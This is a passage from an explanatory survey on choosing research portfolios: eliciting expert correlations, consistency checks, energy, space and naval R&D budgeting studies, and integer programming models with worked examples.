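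Results in the natural sciences look harder to predict. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked models and human experts to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were right 14% to 26% of the time and the experts about 20%. But the experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on results they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated the results. It is therefore worth asking human experts how predictable a result is as well as what they expect. Newer models may do better, but all of these tests involve single experiments, and a ten-year research programme is much harder to forecast.

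### Three ways to ask about a correlation

An expert on one technology may know little about another, so few people are qualified to say how the two are related. Their answers are also hard to check, because seeing whether one pair of projects succeeds together gives almost no information about the correlation. Despite their many surveys, Baker and colleagues had no elicited correlations between nuclear technologies. They assumed a rank correlation of 80% between the costs of three reactor types and then took the cheapest in each simulation. The assumption matters because, if three technologies have the same expected cost and normally distributed errors, the cheapest will on average be 0.38 standard deviations below that cost when the correlation is 0.8, and 0.85 below it when they are independent.

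An analyst can ask an expert for the correlation directly or for a conditional probability: "If the cost of B turns out above your median, what is the chance that the cost of A does too?" The analyst can also ask for a joint probability, the chance that both costs are above their medians. For normally distributed quantities, the three answers are related as follows.

| Correlation | Conditional probability | Joint probability |
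|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 40% |

The joint probability has the smallest range of possible values, so small errors in it change the implied correlation the most. An expert who says 35% instead of 30% raises the implied correlation from 0.31 to 0.59.

In *Assessing dependence*, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) compared six methods of asking people how strongly two quantities are related. In two experiments, business students with some training in statistics judged pairs such as people's height and weight, or a share and a share index, and their answers could be checked against data. Asking directly for a correlation was the most accurate method, and the students found it easier than the others. A seven-point verbal scale, from "very strong negative" to "very strong positive", also worked well. Conditional probabilities came fourth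 in accuracy and were among the worst for consistency. Joint probabilities were the least accurate and often implied impossible correlations.

These results are a reason to try the direct question, but not to trust the answer for research projects. Most people have seen thousands of examples of height and weight, but they have no comparable experience with pairs of fusion reactors. Some other studies reviewed by Werner and colleagues also favour direct questions, but others find that even trained statisticians struggle with them. In one comparison of 14 experts, the better method depended on how the researchers averaged the scores.

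Direct questions have another problem when projects either succeed or fail. If A and B have success probabilities a and b, and both succeed with probability j, the correlation is

r = (j − ab) / sqrt(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

Since j can't exceed the smaller of a and b, the highest possible correlation is often well below 1. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1 it is 0.33, so an expert who gives a correlation of 0.5 has given an impossible answer. Answers to a conditional question have limits too (B's chance of success if A succeeds can't exceed 20% here), but these are easier to explain.

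Werner and colleagues found 53 case studies in which analysts asked experts about dependence. Conditional probabilities were popular despite their poor results in the experiments, mainly because 61% of the models were Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects that need these probabilities as inputs. In 37% of cases, the published account omitted how the analysts combined the experts' answers.

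Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that averaging correlation estimates over several experts, or over several ways of asking the same expert, can improve accuracy, though each added expert or method helps less than the last. Werner and colleagues describe a study of rainfall in which the best judges of single quantities were not the best judges of dependence, so a planner who weights experts by performance may need separate weights for the correlations.

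### Too many questions, and answers that contradict each other

A portfolio of n projects needs n expected returns, n variances and n(n − 1)/2 correlations.

| Projects | Expected returns | Variances | Correlations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 45 | 65 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 190 | 230 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 1,225 | 1,325 |

An expert who spent two minutes on each of the 190 correlations for 20 projects would need more than six hours, and few experts could judge all 20 projects. A first-success objective needs more than pairwise correlations, and specifying the full joint distribution for 20 projects that can each succeed or fail takes 1,048,575 probabilities.

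Analysts usually fill that gap with an assumption. Clemen and Reilly (1999) show how to build a joint distribution from separate distributions and pairwise correlations by assuming that the variables depend on each other as they would in a multivariate normal distribution. This keeps the number of questions manageable, but Werner and colleagues warn that different dependence patterns with the same correlation can give very different chances of extreme results. A planner who mainly fears that all the projects will fail together is therefore relying on an assumed dependence pattern that nobody asked the experts about.

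The correlations must also be consistent with one another. If A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and so do B and C, then A and C can't be unrelated. In general, the correlation between A and C must lie within

r_AB × r_BC ± sqrt((1 − r_AB²) × (1 − r_BC²))

which here means between 0.28 and 1. An expert who considers each pair separately can easily answer 0.1. Mathematicians call a consistent set of covariances positive semidefinite, which means that no combination of the projects has a negative variance. Three projects with equal variances can't all have correlations of −0.6 with each other, for example. The equal-correlation formula would give an equal split between them a variance of −0.07 times that of a single project. An optimizer would strongly favour such a portfolio, since it appears to have less than no risk.

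Software can replace inconsistent correlations with the nearest consistent ones, but the experts may not accept the new figures. The analyst can also calculate the permitted range before each question, which guarantees consistency but makes the questions harder to understand. Averaging the experts' correlation matrices preserves consistency if each matrix is consistent.

### Asking about causes instead

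When correlations are hard to judge directly, analysts usually ask experts why projects would succeed or fail together, and derive the correlations from the answers. Werner and colleagues describe this as adding explanatory variables that are easier to judge and, ideally, independent of one another. In their example of a project with many costs, the analyst could ask about environmental conditions that affect several of them, instead of asking how every pair of costs is related.

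Suppose 20 projects fall into four groups of five, and each group relies on its own assumption. Experts estimate the probability that each assumption holds and the probability that each project succeeds if it does. They give 24 numbers instead of 20 success probabilities and 190 correlations. If every assumption has a probability of 0.5 and every project then succeeds with a probability of 0.6, each project's overall chance of success is 0.3. Two projects in the same group both succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18, so their correlation is (0.18 − 0.09)/0.21 = 0.43. If the assumptions are independent, projects in different groups have zero correlation. The correlations are always consistent because they come from a single model of how the projects work. The model also gives a 93% chance that at least one project succeeds. If all 20 projects relied on the same assumption, that chance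 would be 50%. Planners of COVID-19 vaccine portfolios later used models with this structure.

Actuaries have used a similar method, described by Werner and colleagues, for extreme losses and found it easy. The expert lists reasons A might fail, judges how likely each is to be the cause if A does fail, and then how likely B would be to fail for the same reason. Suppose A and B each have a 62.5% chance of failure. The expert thinks that if A fails, there is a 40% chance that a shared technique doesn't work, in which case B is certain to fail. Otherwise B has a 50% chance of failure. B's chance of failure if A fails is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%, which implies a correlation of 0.2.

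This approach misses any correlation that comes from a cause nobody lists. Two groups that seem to rely on different assumptions may depend on the same supplier, test or mistaken theory. Some models include a background cause to represent everything left out, but the experts then have to guess its probability too.

Disagreement between experts can reveal a common cause that makes projects succeed or fail together. Suppose two experts both consider ten projects in a new field independent, but one gives each project a 50% chance of success and the other gives each 10%. A planner who averages the probabilities first gets 30% per project and a 97% chance of at least one success. A planner who first calculates the chance of at least one success for each expert gets 99.9% and 65%, which average 82.5%. The second method is better if the experts disagree about something that affects the whole field,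 such as whether its basic idea is sound, because the same expert will then be right about all ten projects.

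## Government research budgets: energy, space and defence

Expert estimates help a government divide its research money only if someone turns them into a budget. American planners have tried this for energy and naval research, and researchers tried it for a space agency in a 2009 paper. Few of their methods follow Markowitz closely, and the models' recommendations are much better documented than any government action on them.

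### Judging energy programmes one at a time

In 2005 the US National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, set up six panels to estimate the benefits of six research programmes at the Department of Energy (DOE). The programmes covered coal gasification plants, carbon storage, natural gas production, small local generators, hybrid cars and chemical manufacturing. The council's *Prospective Evaluation of Applied Energy Research and Development at DOE (Phase Two)* (2007) explains the method.

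DOE staff first presented each programme's budget, its goals and the benefits they had calculated it would bring if it met its technical goals. The panel then drew a decision tree of the possible outcomes for technical success and market acceptance, with a probability on each branch. The programme's benefit was the expected benefit with DOE support minus the expected benefit without it.

Suppose a technology is worth $10 billion if it works and people buy it. A panel gives it a 50% chance of working with DOE support and 30% without, and an 80% chance of finding buyers if it works. The expected benefit is $4 billion with support and $2.4 billion without, so the programme's contribution is the difference, $1.6 billion. Much of the gap between $1.6 billion and $10 billion comes from the chance of failure, which the DOE estimates left out. Several panels thought their programme was very unlikely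 to meet its goals on schedule, in some cases because its budget was too small.

The panels repeated the calculation for three scenarios: the government's standard energy forecast, high oil and gas prices, and limits on carbon emissions. They didn't calculate correlations, but a table of benefits by scenario contains some information about them. The figures below are invented.

| Benefit, $ billion | Standard forecast | High prices | Carbon limits |
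|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon storage | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Hybrid cars | 1 | 7 | 1 |

If the scenarios are equally likely, each programme has an expected benefit of 3 and their correlation is −0.5, so funding both reduces risk considerably. This correlation reflects only the economic conditions that affect both programmes, not any technical reason for them to fail together, which panels working on separate programmes could not easily judge.

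The National Research Council left decision-makers to weight the scenarios and made no funding recommendations. It also warned that the method measures a programme's total benefit, while a planner with extra money needs to know what the next dollar would achieve. The benefits of different programmes can't always be added together. If coal gasification plants succeeded, the power system would need more small generators to meet peak demand, which would change the value of the generator programme.

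### Turning expert estimates into a budget

An integrated assessment model is a computer model that links energy, the economy and the climate. It can estimate how much less it would cost to meet a climate target if nuclear power became a fifth cheaper. To choose a research budget, an analyst draws future technology costs from the experts' distributions for each level of funding, runs the model for each draw, averages the results and adds the cost of the research. In most studies, the analyst then picks the budget with the lowest expected cost or highest expected benefit, without a penalty for variance. The recommended budgets are still diversified, because extra money for any one technology brings diminishing returns.

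Baker and Solak (2011), in *Climate change and optimal energy technology R&D policy*, found that the best portfolio for a fixed budget was highly diversified and changed little with the riskiness of climate damage, although the best total budget did depend on that risk. Chan and Anadon, in *Improving Decision Making for Public R&D Investment in Energy*, modelled 25 technologies in six research areas. Progress in one technology could help another, and technologies could compete with or complement each other in the market. They compared US budgets of $3 billion a year, about the existing level, with budgets of up to $10 billion.

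Anadón, Baker and Bosetti (2017) reviewed these and similar studies in *Integrating uncertainty into public energy research and development decisions*. One study, by Anadón, Chan and Lee, concluded that the US could raise public spending on energy research at least tenfold and the returns would still justify the cost. Another, by McJeon, found savings of 100 to 1,000 times the cost of the research for every portfolio it considered. But most studies left some of the available projects unfunded, so the last dollars spent must return much less than the average. Vehicle research, mainly on batteries, received a large share of small budgets, but its share fell as budgets grew because further money improved vehicles less than it improved other technologies.

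The table shows how well some of the main recommendations held up across studies.

| Recommendation | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Spend a larger share on carbon capture if the climate target is stricter | All but one comparison, which used UMass experts |
| Spend the same or a smaller share on nuclear power if the target is stricter | All but one comparison, which used Harvard experts |
| Spend 30% to 80% of the budget on vehicles | All studies that included vehicles |
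| Shift from nuclear power to carbon capture as the total budget grows | Four studies for, two against |

The best budget changed when analysts switched from one team's experts to another's while keeping the same climate model and decision method. It also changed when they kept the experts and switched the climate model. The most durable conclusion is that stricter targets favour technologies that make the energy system more flexible, such as carbon capture, electricity storage and cleaner vehicles.

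Solar power received the smallest share in most of the studies, but this is weak evidence against it. Solar research programmes were cheap compared with nuclear ones, many of the climate models represented variable power sources poorly, and the experts underestimated how quickly solar costs would fall.

### Keeping every portfolio that could be best

In *Robust Portfolio Decision Analysis*, Baker, Bosetti and Salo (2020) propose a way to choose research portfolios without averaging the experts' probabilities, which hides their disagreements, or relying on one team's experts, which ignores the others. One portfolio dominates another if it is at least as good under every credible set of beliefs and better under at least one. The planner discards all dominated portfolios, then classifies projects as core if they appear in all the remaining portfolios, borderline if they appear in some, and exterior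 if they appear in none.

Suppose a goal is worth 100, one success is enough to meet it, and each of three independent projects costs 10. One expert gives projects A, B and C success probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.15. Another gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The table shows the expected benefit minus cost.

| Projects funded | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 |
| B | 30 | 10 |
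| C | 5 | 10 |
| A and B | 50 | 48 |
| A and C | 37.5 | 48 |
| B and C | 29 | 16 |
| A, B and C | 44.5 | 44.4 |

Only two portfolios remain, A alone and A with B. The planner should therefore fund A and reject C, even though both experts think C would be worth funding by itself. Once A is funded, C adds too little to cover its cost. B is borderline, so any further investigation should focus on it.

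The planner can discard a portfolio that is worse than another under both experts' beliefs without deciding how much to trust each expert, because it is also worse under any weighted average of those beliefs. If later evidence rules out one expert's view, A stays in the core and C stays out. But a third expert with very different views could change both results, and if experts disagree enough, every project is borderline.

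Baker and colleagues applied the method to the three sets of energy surveys from UMass, Harvard and FEEM. A planner could fund each of five technologies at a low, middle or high level, which gives 3⁵ = 243 portfolios. They minimized

expected cost of limiting warming to about 2°C + 4 × cost of research

where the 4 reflects the theory that a dollar of research can cost society more than a dollar. Thirteen portfolios survived. The table shows four that common decision rules would select, all with high funding for biomass electricity. Costs are present values in 2005 dollars. (The paper labels its research costs as millions of dollars a year, but Anadón and colleagues give the same figures as present values in billions, which fit the funding levels in the surveys.)

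| | Best for UMass | Best for equal weights | Smallest maximum regret | Best for Harvard, FEEM and the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | Low | Low | Middle | High |
| Nuclear | Middle | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| Biofuels | Middle | Middle | High | Low |
| Carbon capture | Low | Middle | Middle | High |
| Research cost, $ billion | 47 | 59 | 78 | 239 |
| Total cost, Harvard beliefs, $ trillion | 22.7 | 21.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 |
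| Total cost, FEEM beliefs, $ trillion | 25.4 | 24.4 | 24.2 | 22.7 |
| Total cost, UMass beliefs, $ trillion | 15.1 | 15.2 | 16.2 | 20.0 |

The recommended research budget depends heavily on which experts the planner believes. Spread over 20 years at a 3% discount rate, a $59 billion portfolio costs about $4 billion a year and a $239 billion portfolio about $16 billion. The $239 billion portfolio saves $1.7 trillion compared with the equal-weights portfolio if FEEM's experts are right, but costs $4.8 trillion more if UMass's are.

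High funding for biomass electricity is in the core, and low funding for nuclear power is exterior. A government could act on both conclusions without resolving the disagreement between the teams. The teams disagreed most about solar power and biofuels, so Baker and colleagues suggested further studies of those two.

The published costs have some problems. Three of the thirteen portfolios are dominated by others in the list, although removing them doesn't change which choices are core or exterior. Two other portfolios are identical except that one spends $2 billion more on solar research. Under UMass's beliefs, this raises the total cost by $315 billion, but it is hard to see how better solar panels could make a climate target so much more expensive. Part of the cause may be the way costs were estimated, by reweighting 1,000 simulated futures to match each team's beliefs. If so, some of the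 apparent disagreement about solar power may come from the calculation rather than the experts.

The choice of 4 as the multiplier also affects whether extra nuclear research is justified. Two of the portfolios differ only in that one spends $159 billion more on it. Each extra dollar lowers the cost of meeting the target by about $3.50 under Harvard's beliefs, $2.90 under FEEM's and $6.20 under UMass's. The spending is therefore justified only under UMass's beliefs if the multiplier is 4, but under all three sets of beliefs if it is 2. Moving carbon capture from low to middle funding saves $77 per dollar under Harvard's beliefs and $89 under FEEM's, but nothing under UMass's.

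### Whether energy budgets followed the models

The clearest evidence of official use comes from the US Department of Energy. Pugh, Clarke and colleagues (2011), in *Energy R&D portfolio analysis based on climate change mitigation*, describe two analyses that informed the department's funding decisions about applied energy research. In slides, Pugh, Marlay and colleagues (2009) had stated the problem as getting the greatest climate benefit from a limited budget. In *Comment*, published in the same journal as the 2011 paper, Van Vuuren and Kram (2011) responded that such results depend on the model, the climate target and other assumptions about technology, so planners should check them against other studies.

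It is hard to tell how much these analyses changed the budget. In 2017 Anadón and colleagues described public decisions on energy research as generally opaque, because outsiders couldn't see the goals or cost assumptions behind them.

Past spending looks nothing like an optimized climate portfolio. In *Technology Portfolios*, Grubler and Fuss (2012) compared public spending on energy research in International Energy Agency member countries with the average emission cuts from each type of technology across a set of scenarios for this century.

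| | Share of public research, 1974–2008 | Share of emission cuts, 2000–2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 54% | 8% |
| Fossil fuels | 13% | 6% |
| Energy efficiency | 9% | 59% |
| Renewables | 9% | 18% |
| Other | 16% | 8% |

Governments spent more on nuclear fusion alone than on energy efficiency. They had reasons other than climate change to fund nuclear power, and a technology can cut emissions without much public research, so this doesn't prove that they chose badly. The optimization models could not have corrected any bias against efficiency. Anadón and colleagues knew of no published elicitations on efficiency in homes or industry, so there were no estimates to put into the models.

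The most recent assessment is *Informed investments in clean energy technologies* by Trancik, Baker and colleagues (2025), several of whom built these models. They conclude that the research is only beginning to inform decisions and that governments and companies could use it much more widely. One reason they suggest for its limited use is that many methods take a lot of work and are hard for outsiders to inspect. They want simpler models that planners can test against past data and explore for themselves, and they include robust portfolio decision analysis among the recent advances. Where nobody can give reliable probabilities, they say it is often appropriate to diversify fully across the available energy technologies until more information arrives, which is close to the argument for an equal split under extreme uncertainty.

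### A space agency's budget

*R&D Activity Selection Process* (2009), a paper in IEEE Transactions on Engineering Management, uses Markowitz's model more directly. Its process, designed for large public and non-profit research organizations, starts with the programme's objectives, divides the budget among applications and technology areas, and then selects individual activities. The division depends on estimates of risk and return for each area and project. The paper demonstrates the process with a space agency scenario, so it provides no evidence of results from a real budget.

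For a space agency, an application might be navigation or Earth observation, and a technology area might be propulsion or power supply. Considering both makes sense because it reveals different common causes of failure. If a government loses interest in Earth observation, every project for that application suffers. A flaw in a new type of thruster affects missions in several applications.

A space agency sells few of its results, so a planner may have to score returns on a scale instead of estimating them in money. Scoring can change which project the planner chooses, because an average or variance of scores is only meaningful if equal differences in score represent equal differences in value. Suppose project X will certainly score 3 out of 5, while Y is equally likely to score 1 or 5. Both have an expected score of 3, so any risk-averse planner prefers X. But if scores of 1, 3 and 5 correspond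 to benefits of $1 million, $10 million and $100 million, Y's expected benefit is $50.5 million and X's is $10 million, so a planner with low risk aversion should choose Y.

Scores have other disadvantages. They can help divide a fixed budget but can't show whether it should be larger, because nobody can subtract a cost in dollars from a benefit in points. The risk-aversion parameter becomes an exchange rate between points and squared points, which is hard to choose sensibly. Risk scores for individual areas also don't measure correlation, so the planner still has to estimate which areas would fail together.

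### Naval research projects

RAND, an American research organization, faced the same difficulty when it adapted its PortMan method for the US Office of Naval Research. An earlier version for DOE had valued research on materials by the money it would save on energy, but military usefulness has no such price. Silberglitt, Sherry and colleagues (2004), in *Portfolio Analysis and Management for Naval Research and Development*, therefore used an imagined war in which the US defends a small island ally against a larger neighbour. They calculated each project's value as

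expected value = capability × performance potential × transition probability

Capability is the military value of what the project aims to make possible, both in the island war and in other scenarios. Performance potential measures how closely the project, if successful, would match the performance the military needs. Transition probability is the chance that the research succeeds and the fleet eventually uses the result.

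A panel of naval officers and senior civilian officials scored 20 applied research projects in command, control and communications. Each score had a written description to help members use the scales consistently. They scored the projects independently, saw a summary of everyone's answers, and scored them again. They then discussed the largest disagreements by telephone before two more rounds of scoring.

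Multiplying the factors penalizes a project that is very weak on any one of them. The naval office's own screening process at the time scored proposals from 1 to 10 for technological value and for transition potential, and added the two scores. A brilliant idea that the fleet would probably never use, with scores of 9 and 1, got the same total as a proposal with 5 and 5, whereas multiplication gives them 9 and 25. The product still depends on the scales, since a project with a transition score of 4 isn't necessarily twice as likely to make the transition as one with a score of 2.

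Silberglitt and colleagues plotted each project's transition probability against the product of the other two factors. They advised the office to give enough money to projects that did well on both. Managers could make the most difference by helping to develop better transition plans for projects with high potential value but poor prospects of reaching the fleet. Without that help, the researchers might abandon the plans or settle for a less ambitious use.

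This version of PortMan evaluates each project separately and uses no covariances. The range of uncertainty it shows for a project reflects differences of opinion within the panel, not how far the project's results might vary. If five highly rated projects all relied on the same communications network, the chart would not show this shared dependence. Silberglitt and colleagues presented the exercise as a demonstration, cautioned against treating it as an accurate evaluation of the 20 projects, and recommended that the office try the method on a real portfolio.

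Later versions do evaluate whole portfolios. In *Choosing Defense Project Portfolios* (2012), Chow, Silberglitt and colleagues search billions or trillions of project combinations for the one most likely to meet a set of military requirements within a cost limit. *Toward Affordable Systems III* (2012) applies the method to US Army projects in engineering and manufacturing development.

An objective of this kind favours a different kind of diversification. Suppose the Army must meet three independent requirements and has one project for each, with chances of success of 90%, 90% and 30%. The chance of meeting all three is 24%. Adding a second project with a 90% chance of meeting the first requirement raises this to only 27%, while adding one with a 30% chance of meeting the third raises it to 41%. The less promising project is the better addition because it strengthens the weakest part of the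 portfolio.

More recent work at the US Department of Defense concerns buying equipment more than choosing research, but it shows a practical obstacle to any portfolio model. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center (2023) tried to widen the use of data in the department's reviews of related acquisition programmes, and found basic gaps in reporting that made the programmes hard to manage as portfolios. Without consistent records of what each programme costs and achieves, a planner will struggle to estimate its expected return, let alone its correlation with the others. The Center's follow-up (2024) covers a decision-support tool that Purdue University developed for these reviews.

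## Projects that cannot be divided or judged separately

A planner who has scored every project still has to choose a set that fits the budget. Brandenburg and Stedry (1966), in *Planning and Budgeting in a Multiphase R&D Process*, observed that nobody can "develop half a product", so many research choices are yes or no. Projects may also share a component, a team or a market, so the value of one depends on which others the planner funds. Integer programming, which is optimization with some variables restricted to whole numbers, can handle both problems.

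### Choosing whole projects

Let x be 1 if the planner funds a project and 0 if not. If v is a project's value and c its cost, the planner maximizes

v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + ... + v_n x_n

subject to c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + ... + c_n x_n ≤ budget, with every x equal to 0 or 1. Mathematicians call this the knapsack problem, after the task of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size.

Suppose project A costs 6 and is worth 13, while B and C each cost 5 and are worth 10. The budget is 10. A has the highest value per unit of cost, so a planner who works down a ranked list funds A first and has 4 left, which is too little for B or C. This gives a total value of 13, while funding B and C would use the whole budget and give 20.

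| Budget | Best set | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 9 | A | 13 |
| 10 | B and C | 20 |
| 11 to 15 | A and either B or C | 23 |
| 16 | A, B and C | 33 |

Project A is in the best set at a budget of 9, drops out at 10 and returns at 11. A planner whose budget grows therefore can't simply add the next project on the list. The value of one more unit of budget also varies, from 7 at a budget of 9 to 3 at 10 and nothing at 11.

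If the planner could fund part of a project, the best plan at a budget of 10 would be all of A and 80% of B, worth 21. This divisible version is much easier to solve, and its value is never lower than that of the yes-or-no version. *Controlled Discovery and Localization of Signals via Bayesian Linear Programming* (2022) explains that with a single budget, the best divisible plan splits at most one project. *Approximating Quadratic 0-1 Programming via SOCP* (2013) gives the general rule that with p budget limits, the plan splits at most p projects.

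A planner can therefore solve the divisible version and drop the split projects. This does poorly with three large projects, giving 13 instead of 20. If there is only one budget and no project accounts for more than 2% of the total value, it loses at most 2%, so indivisibility matters most to a funder with a few big projects. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) proves a similar result for choosing which people should receive a treatment, where the difference per person between the divisible and indivisible versions disappears as the number of people grows.

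### Projects that affect each other

*Interdependencies among projects in project portfolio management* distinguishes resource, technological and market links. Two projects may need the same laboratory, use the same component or sell to the same customers. Models usually represent these links by adding a term w × x₁ × x₂ for each interacting pair, where w is the value gained or lost if the planner funds both.

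If B and C compete for the same customers and this reduces their combined value by 8, together they are worth 10 + 10 − 8 = 12. A, worth 13, is then the best choice again for a budget of 10. A shared component can make a pair of projects more attractive by reducing their cost. If A and B both need a component that costs 1, the planner pays for it once, so the two projects cost 10 instead of 11. They then fit the budget and are worth 23.

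Most integer programming software works best when the choices aren't multiplied together. The analyst therefore replaces the product x_B × x_C with a new variable y and adds four conditions:

y ≤ x_B

y ≤ x_C

y ≥ x_B + x_C − 1

y ≥ 0

The third condition forces y to be 1 if the planner funds both projects, and the first two force y to be 0 if the planner leaves out either one. So y always equals the product, and the overlap enters the objective as −8y.

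Choosing among indivisible projects is hard because twenty projects can form about a million sets, and fifty can form more than a quadrillion. Software avoids checking every set by taking a group of sets and solving the problem as if projects could be divided. The resulting value is at least as good as that of any set in the group, so if it is worse than the best set found so far, the software can discard the whole group.

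Interactions make the optimistic value much less useful, so the software has to examine many more groups. Without the overlap, the divisible version gives 21 at a budget of 10, close to the true best of 20. With the overlap, the true best falls to 13, but the divisible version still gives 21. It funds A and 40% each of B and C. Since 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 is negative, y can be zero, and the overlap does not reduce the total.

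### Adding variance

The square of 0 is 0 and the square of 1 is 1, so x² = x for a yes-or-no choice. For projects funded in full, the portfolio's variance is therefore

V = sum of s²x over all projects + sum of 2 × covariance × x₁x₂ over all pairs

Maximizing E − λV is now a quadratic integer problem. Each project's own variance, s², reduces its value by λs², and a positive covariance between two projects reduces their combined value, as an overlap would.

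Suppose A has a standard deviation of 4, B and C each have one of 5, and λ = 0.15. A scores 13 − 0.15 × 16 = 10.6. If B and C are independent, they score 20 − 0.15 × 50 = 12.5 and are still the best choice at a budget of 10. If their correlation is 0.5, their joint variance rises to 75 and their score falls to 8.75, so A is better.

Diversification can reduce variance in Markowitz's model because adding an independent asset means holding less of the others. But when projects must be funded in full, adding an independent one always raises the total variance, so a cautious planner may leave money unspent.

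When projects must be funded whole, the efficient frontier also breaks up into separate points, and varying λ cannot find some of them. Suppose three portfolios fit the budget, with expected returns of 10, 14 and 20 and variances of 10, 22 and 30. The middle one is efficient, but one of the other two scores higher at every λ. A planner who can't accept a variance above 25 would miss it by varying λ, but would find it by maximizing expected return within that limit.

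Lu, Maguluri and colleagues (2017) note in *On Optimal Portfolios of Dynamic Resource Allocations* that earlier programming models of project portfolios often ignored correlations because including them made the calculations too complex. Their model includes correlations and limits the variance in each period. It avoids the integer problem by letting the planner divide resources in any proportion and assuming that returns are proportional to the amount invested.

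### From capital budgeting to research laboratories

These models came from capital budgeting, the choice of factories and machines. Weingartner's *Capital Budgeting of Interrelated Projects* (1966) surveyed methods for projects that depend on or exclude each other, including those in research budgets. *Capital-Budgeting Decisions Involving Combinations of Risky Investments* (1966) proposed judging a set of investments by what it adds to the expected value and variance of the whole firm, so the planner must also count the projects already under way.

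Brandenburg and Stedry adapted an earlier model by Weingartner to a laboratory in which research projects make development projects possible. They expressed these links as conditions on the yes-or-no choices of projects. In the table, D stands for development and R for research.

| Relationship | Condition |
|---|---|
| D needs R | x_D ≤ x_R |
| D needs either R1 or R2 | x_D ≤ x_R1 + x_R2 |
| D needs both R1 and R2 | x_D ≤ x_R1 and x_D ≤ x_R2 |
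| The planner may fund only one of D1, D2 and D3 | x_D1 + x_D2 + x_D3 ≤ 1 |

The last condition also applies when several projects need the same scientist, who can work on only one of them. With such conditions, the model can select a research project that earns nothing itself but makes several profitable developments possible. If one development wouldn't earn enough to cover the cost of the research it needs, the laboratory should look for others that could use the same results.

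Brandenburg and Stedry also used the model to question fixed research budgets. Solving it with and without the budget limit shows how much profit the firm gives up to limit its spending on uncertain research. Computers of the time could solve large integer problems only in special cases, so Brandenburg and Stedry suggested other ways to avoid fractional projects, such as relaxing the budget. In the three-project example, raising the budget from 10 to 11 eliminates them.

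*Analytical Effectiveness of Mathematical Models for R&D Project Selection*, published in 1973, tested four programming models on data from thirty real projects. It compared their portfolios with management's own allocations, a simple pro-rata split, and the allocation that would have been best given which projects succeeded. It concluded that the models could help if managers used them at the right stage of a project's life, and that the best model depended on the manager's objectives. Using real projects made this a better test than an invented example, though thirty projects are few for comparing four models.

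### Boeing's matrix of dependencies

A standing objection is that researchers published these models far more than companies used them, and surveys of research managers have generally supported it. Publication continued. In *Research and Development Project Selection*, Filiz Turkmen and Topcu (2021) found six papers on choosing research projects from before 1990 and 70 from 2000 onwards in two databases. These papers cover many methods besides integer programming.

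In *Technology portfolio management*, Dickinson, Thornton and Graves (2001) describe a model they developed to help Boeing choose among projects for improving product development. It followed Dickinson's 1999 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Existing methods assumed that projects were independent and that managers would evaluate them all in one funding cycle, but neither was true at Boeing.

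Their model uses a dependency matrix, a numerical table of how much each project depends on each of the others. This allows for partial dependence, whereas Brandenburg and Stedry's conditions make a development project either possible or impossible. Each project is either selected or rejected, and the objective is nonlinear because the benefit of one project depends on which others are selected. The model also balances risk, cost, benefit and the company's overall objectives.

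An invented example shows why dependencies matter. A new measuring system costs 4 and is worth only 2 by itself. Two automation projects cost 5 each and are worth 10 each with the measuring system, but only 5 each without it. A fourth, independent project costs 4 and is worth 9.

| Budget | Projects funded | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Both automation projects and the independent one | 5 + 5 + 9 = 19 |
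| 14 | Both automation projects and the measuring system | 10 + 10 + 2 = 22 |
| 9 | One automation project and the independent one | 5 + 9 = 14 |
| 9 | One automation project and the measuring system | 10 + 2 = 12 |

A planner who judged the projects separately would never choose the measuring system. It is worth funding at a budget of 14, when two other projects can use it, but not at a budget of 9.

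Planning over several periods makes the problem larger. Ghasemzadeh, Archer and Iyogun, in *A Zero-One Model for Project Portfolio Selection and Scheduling*, use yes-or-no choices to select and schedule projects together. Such a model can give each project a separate variable for every year in which it could start. Ten projects can be combined in 1,024 ways, but if each can start in any of four years or not at all, the number of possible plans rises to almost 9.8 million.

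Once the Boeing team had found the best portfolio, they could use the model to evaluate small changes to it quickly. This is probably as useful as the optimum, because managers often have reasons for preferring a project that the model leaves out. They can then see how far a portfolio with that project falls short of the optimum. Sampath's 2018 dissertation takes a similar approach. Its yes-or-no model constructs an efficient frontier so that managers can compare portfolios on many criteria and apply their own experience before deciding.

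The Boeing case shows that a large company thought the problem worth modelling. *A Decision-Making Framework for Project Portfolio Planning at Intel Corporation*, which cites the Boeing article, covers a second large company. Two examples don't refute a claim about industry as a whole, and a company can use a model without improving its results.

### General Motors and the value of a partly funded project

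Beaujon, Marin and McDonald (2001), in *Balancing and optimizing a portfolio of R&D projects*, examined whether indivisibility matters much in practice. Their model either funds a project in full or rejects it, subject to constraints that include capital, staff numbers and the company's strategic intentions. They compared it with versions that allow partial funding, using a test problem based on how General Motors selected its research projects.

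Whether to fund part of a project depends on what the partly funded project is worth. In the three-project example with a budget of 10, the divisible plan funds A and 80% of B. This plan is better than funding B and C only if 80% of B's funding achieves more than 70% of B's value. The table shows three possibilities.

| Value of B with 80% of its funding | Value of A and part of B | Value of B and C |
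|---|---|---|
| 8 (value proportional to funding) | 21 | 20 |
| 6.4 (value proportional to funding squared) | 19.4 | 20 |
| 0 (all or nothing) | 13 | 20 |

Beaujon and colleagues tried several plausible assumptions. Their examples suggested that a nonlinear relationship between funding and value might be best, but nobody knew what form it should take. They therefore preferred the simple version, which treats projects as divisible. It can run on a spreadsheet even for fairly large problems, and it gave "reasonable results" on the General Motors test.

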